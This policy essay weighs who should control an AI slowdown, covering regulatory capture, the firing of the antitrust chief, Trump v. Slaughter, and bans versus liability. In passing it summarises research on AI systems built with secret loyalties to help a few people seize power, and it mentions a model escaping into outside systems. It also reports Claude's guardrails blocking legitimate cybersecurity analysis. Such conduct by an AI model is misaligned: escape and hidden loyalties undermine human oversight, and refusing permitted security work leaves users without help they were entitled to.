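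These are real sacrifices, and it is hard to see how giving up some of its lead would help Anthropic protect it. But the company chose them and can end them when it likes. Its reply is also less convincing for a joint slowdown, which Amodei said would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that careful companies shouldn't lose out, but a smaller rival could reasonably read it as a promise that the leaders will stay in front.

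So the charge is strong against costly tests that the leading companies help write, but fairly weak against a waiting period that applies only to the biggest developers.

### Capture, favouritism and missing expertise

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The second claim is unfair, because Amodei does want a defined process for blocking models, but a process doesn't give officials good motives or the knowledge to use it.

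Stigler's theory applies to government control as much as to a private pact. If an agency could decide which models a company may train, every developer would want influence over it. Meta had put $65 million into politics before withdrawing $25 million of it in the autumn, according to a report quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, another post by thezvi.

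The government also has few experts of its own. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* puts CAISI's funding at $10 million, while Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the rules OpenAI proposed in the spring spelled out how federal law would override state law, but left policymakers to work out much of how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would assess the models. An agency without the experts to do this work will have to ask the companies for help.

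The suspension of Fable 5 in June showed how poorly explained state control can affect foreign customers. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent a letter and foreign customers lost access within hours. "A company or a country could just decide to turn off access one day," said Frosst. Cohere, which sells models that customers can run on their own computers, received a "huge number" of inquiries afterwards. It has a commercial reason to warn against both Silicon Valley and Washington, but the warning is sound.

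### The removal of the antitrust chief

Gail Slater ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for less than a year before announcing her departure on 12 February 2026. The White House had asked her to resign, according to Bloomberg News reporting in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Chief’s Exit Shakes Up Private Litigants, States* (2026). Her division was weeks away from taking Live Nation to trial.

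She had already lost several disputes inside the department. Senior officials overruled her team's attempt to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s antitrust chief quits amid White House lobbying turmoil* (2026). Live Nation's executives and lobbyists had also negotiated with senior officials outside her division, and Semafor reported that lobbyists from Trump's movement had pressed her to drop the case against the company. The department settled that case after she left.

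There are other explanations. Proskauer's *Exit Stage Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis, describes a struggle over who controlled the process more than a disagreement about the law. It also relays a report that the CIA director contradicted what Slater said about consulting the intelligence agencies over the Juniper deal. According to a Semafor commentary, the Justice Department did have management problems, but the main message was that Trump wanted more deals. Omeed Assefi, who temporarily replaced Slater, said that "lobbyists weren't created in 2025" and that he would meet anyone.

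This shows that companies could appeal to the superiors of the official in charge and get a better result. It doesn't prove corruption, and officials are allowed to disagree with a subordinate. An AI company seeking a business review letter or a Section 708 agreement would have to go through the same department. A developer close to the White House might get its agreement approved on easy terms or have a rival's rejected. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted, would have reason to worry that a competitor could get its agreement rejected.

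### Officials who want the technology for themselves

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize power. Past plotters needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. A future leader might replace them with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that the army later relies on, or keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade.

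A chief executive could do some of this too, so the report is an argument against giving any small group exclusive access, including a company's leaders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* makes the related point that the values and interests of staff limit what a president can do. It suggests that Congress should have a say over major government uses of AI, roughly as the Senate does over senior appointments.

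A slowdown could make exclusive government access more likely. Suppose the government blocked the public release of a model for a year while an intelligence agency went on using it. The block would look like a safety measure to the public but would give officials a year's advantage over everyone else. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI much as they took control of tanks and missiles. He accepts that the security risks are real but fears leaving the models to spies or "capricious political appointees". Any rule that pauses AI for the public should therefore also cover the government's own use, or include a public explanation of why it doesn't.

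### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an independent agency

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made it much harder to use an obvious solution, which is to give the decision to an agency that the president doesn't control.

Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law let him remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same protection. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove those who use it on his behalf.

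According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated an agency as using executive power when it issues binding rules, judges cases internally or sues in federal court. An agency that set capability thresholds or blocked training would almost certainly be using that power, so the president could fire its leaders for holding back a model he wanted or approving one from a company he disliked.

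The Federal Reserve kept its protection because the Court found that it has a "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. Even the Fed ruling was narrow. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the Court said the administration had not let the Fed official argue her case.

Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as wanting officials to stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". His concern is similar to the complaint that nobody elected Amodei. Independent commissioners aren't elected either, so anyone who wants an agency to resist the president has to accept that it will be less accountable to voters.

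Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency can act, or a vote large enough to need someone from the minority party. These rules would make it harder for a president to abuse the agency, but easier for him to paralyse it by firing members and not replacing them. If developers may train unless the agency objects, an empty agency lets them all go ahead. But if they need its approval first, none of them can train while it is empty, so a president who wanted fast AI development would have to keep it staffed.

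Federal judges are the better protected alternative, since no president can fire them. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts named their courts as an example of offices that don't necessarily hold executive power. Congress could let an agency investigate a model but leave the lasting decision to a judge.

### Rules that would restrain both sides

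Anthropic proposed something like this in the draft bill it circulated in the autumn. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would ask a court to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the power to halt a model was substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. thezvi objected that the government has to stop a dangerous model immediately and argue afterwards, because some mistakes can't be undone.

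A time limit could satisfy both. A federal judge can already issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. If a similar limit had applied to the June order against Fable 5, the government would have had to justify that order in court by 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls. The government would also have had to give written reasons, which Anthropic never received.

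Longer time limits would also make it easier for Congress to take power back from an agency. Justice Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter* that Congress may need enough votes to override a veto to do this, since presidents won't want to lose that power. If the agency's powers expired after three years, a president couldn't keep them by vetoing a bill. But a useful safety limit could also lapse because Congress was busy or divided, as the Defense Production Act did in 2025.

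Published standards would make favouritism easier to spot. If the law names the test and the passing score, an official can't easily fail Anthropic and pass xAI for the same result. But a company can prepare for a published test, and thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined developer couldn't game. Lawmakers can also set the standard too high. He complains that the Hugging Face attack would have fallen below the draft bill's risk threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. Cimino says the draft also required companies to report when a model escaped and got into outside systems, which would seem to cover that attack.

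Outside evaluators need protection from the company and from the government. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges as saying that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. A law could fix that by giving evaluators a right of access. It should also stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, a problem Cimino says Anthropic is still working on. "Jury duty" for AI researchers, an idea raised on ChinaTalk's podcast, might bring in people who don't depend on one company for future work.

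If the evaluators sent their safety findings to CAISI, a congressional office and the company's board at the same time, no single official or executive could suppress them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, would be a natural choice for the congressional office. It could publish a warning but not block a model, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove, such as the head of the GAO, may not carry out the laws. More recipients would also increase the risk of leaks, so model weights and code should stay inside the company.

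### The view that development should stop

Some people think arguing over who sets the pace misses the point. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Representative Greg Casar wrote after Amodei's November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If nobody knows how to control such a system, even a careful regulator can't choose a safe pace, and a waiting period only postpones the disaster.

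Amodei replies that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. thezvi points out that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined, which would separate his fear of China from his confidence in the technology.

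A ban wouldn't remove the need to trust the state. Officials would have to define the forbidden systems, inspect data centres and punish offenders, and the government would have to obey the ban itself. A flat ban would leave officials less room for favouritism than licensing, because the law would contain no exceptions for them to sell. But if experts are right that AI can be made safe with more work, a permanent ban would give up its benefits.

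### The view that competition and lawsuits are enough

David Sacks and Jensen Huang would rely mainly on existing law, and Zuckerberg thinks customers and liability already give developers enough reason to be careful.

The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for the value of competition. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face couldn't use Claude to analyse the attack because the model's guardrails blocked much cybersecurity work, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. If every developer had followed one strict standard, Hugging Face might have had no model to use.

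But lawsuits work poorly for very large disasters. If a company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most $500 billion, so the threat of lawsuits would make them weigh only a quarter of the harm. Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, argues that markets and liability often deal badly with such risks, which often call for deliberate regulation. He makes this argument even though he doesn't favor strict rules and feared that policymakers would panic and overreact. Amodei also wants both regulation and liability.

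A company can also face legal risk whether it moves quickly or just calls for caution. A victim could sue it for moving too fast, while subscribers are already suing four developers over public statements in favour of slowing down.

Courts could still impose a slowdown that neither Trump nor the companies chose. Eight states suing OpenAI want a judge to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, according to thezvi. They also want the judge to stop the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that those models will share human values. A judge would probably hesitate to go that far, but the president couldn't veto such an order.
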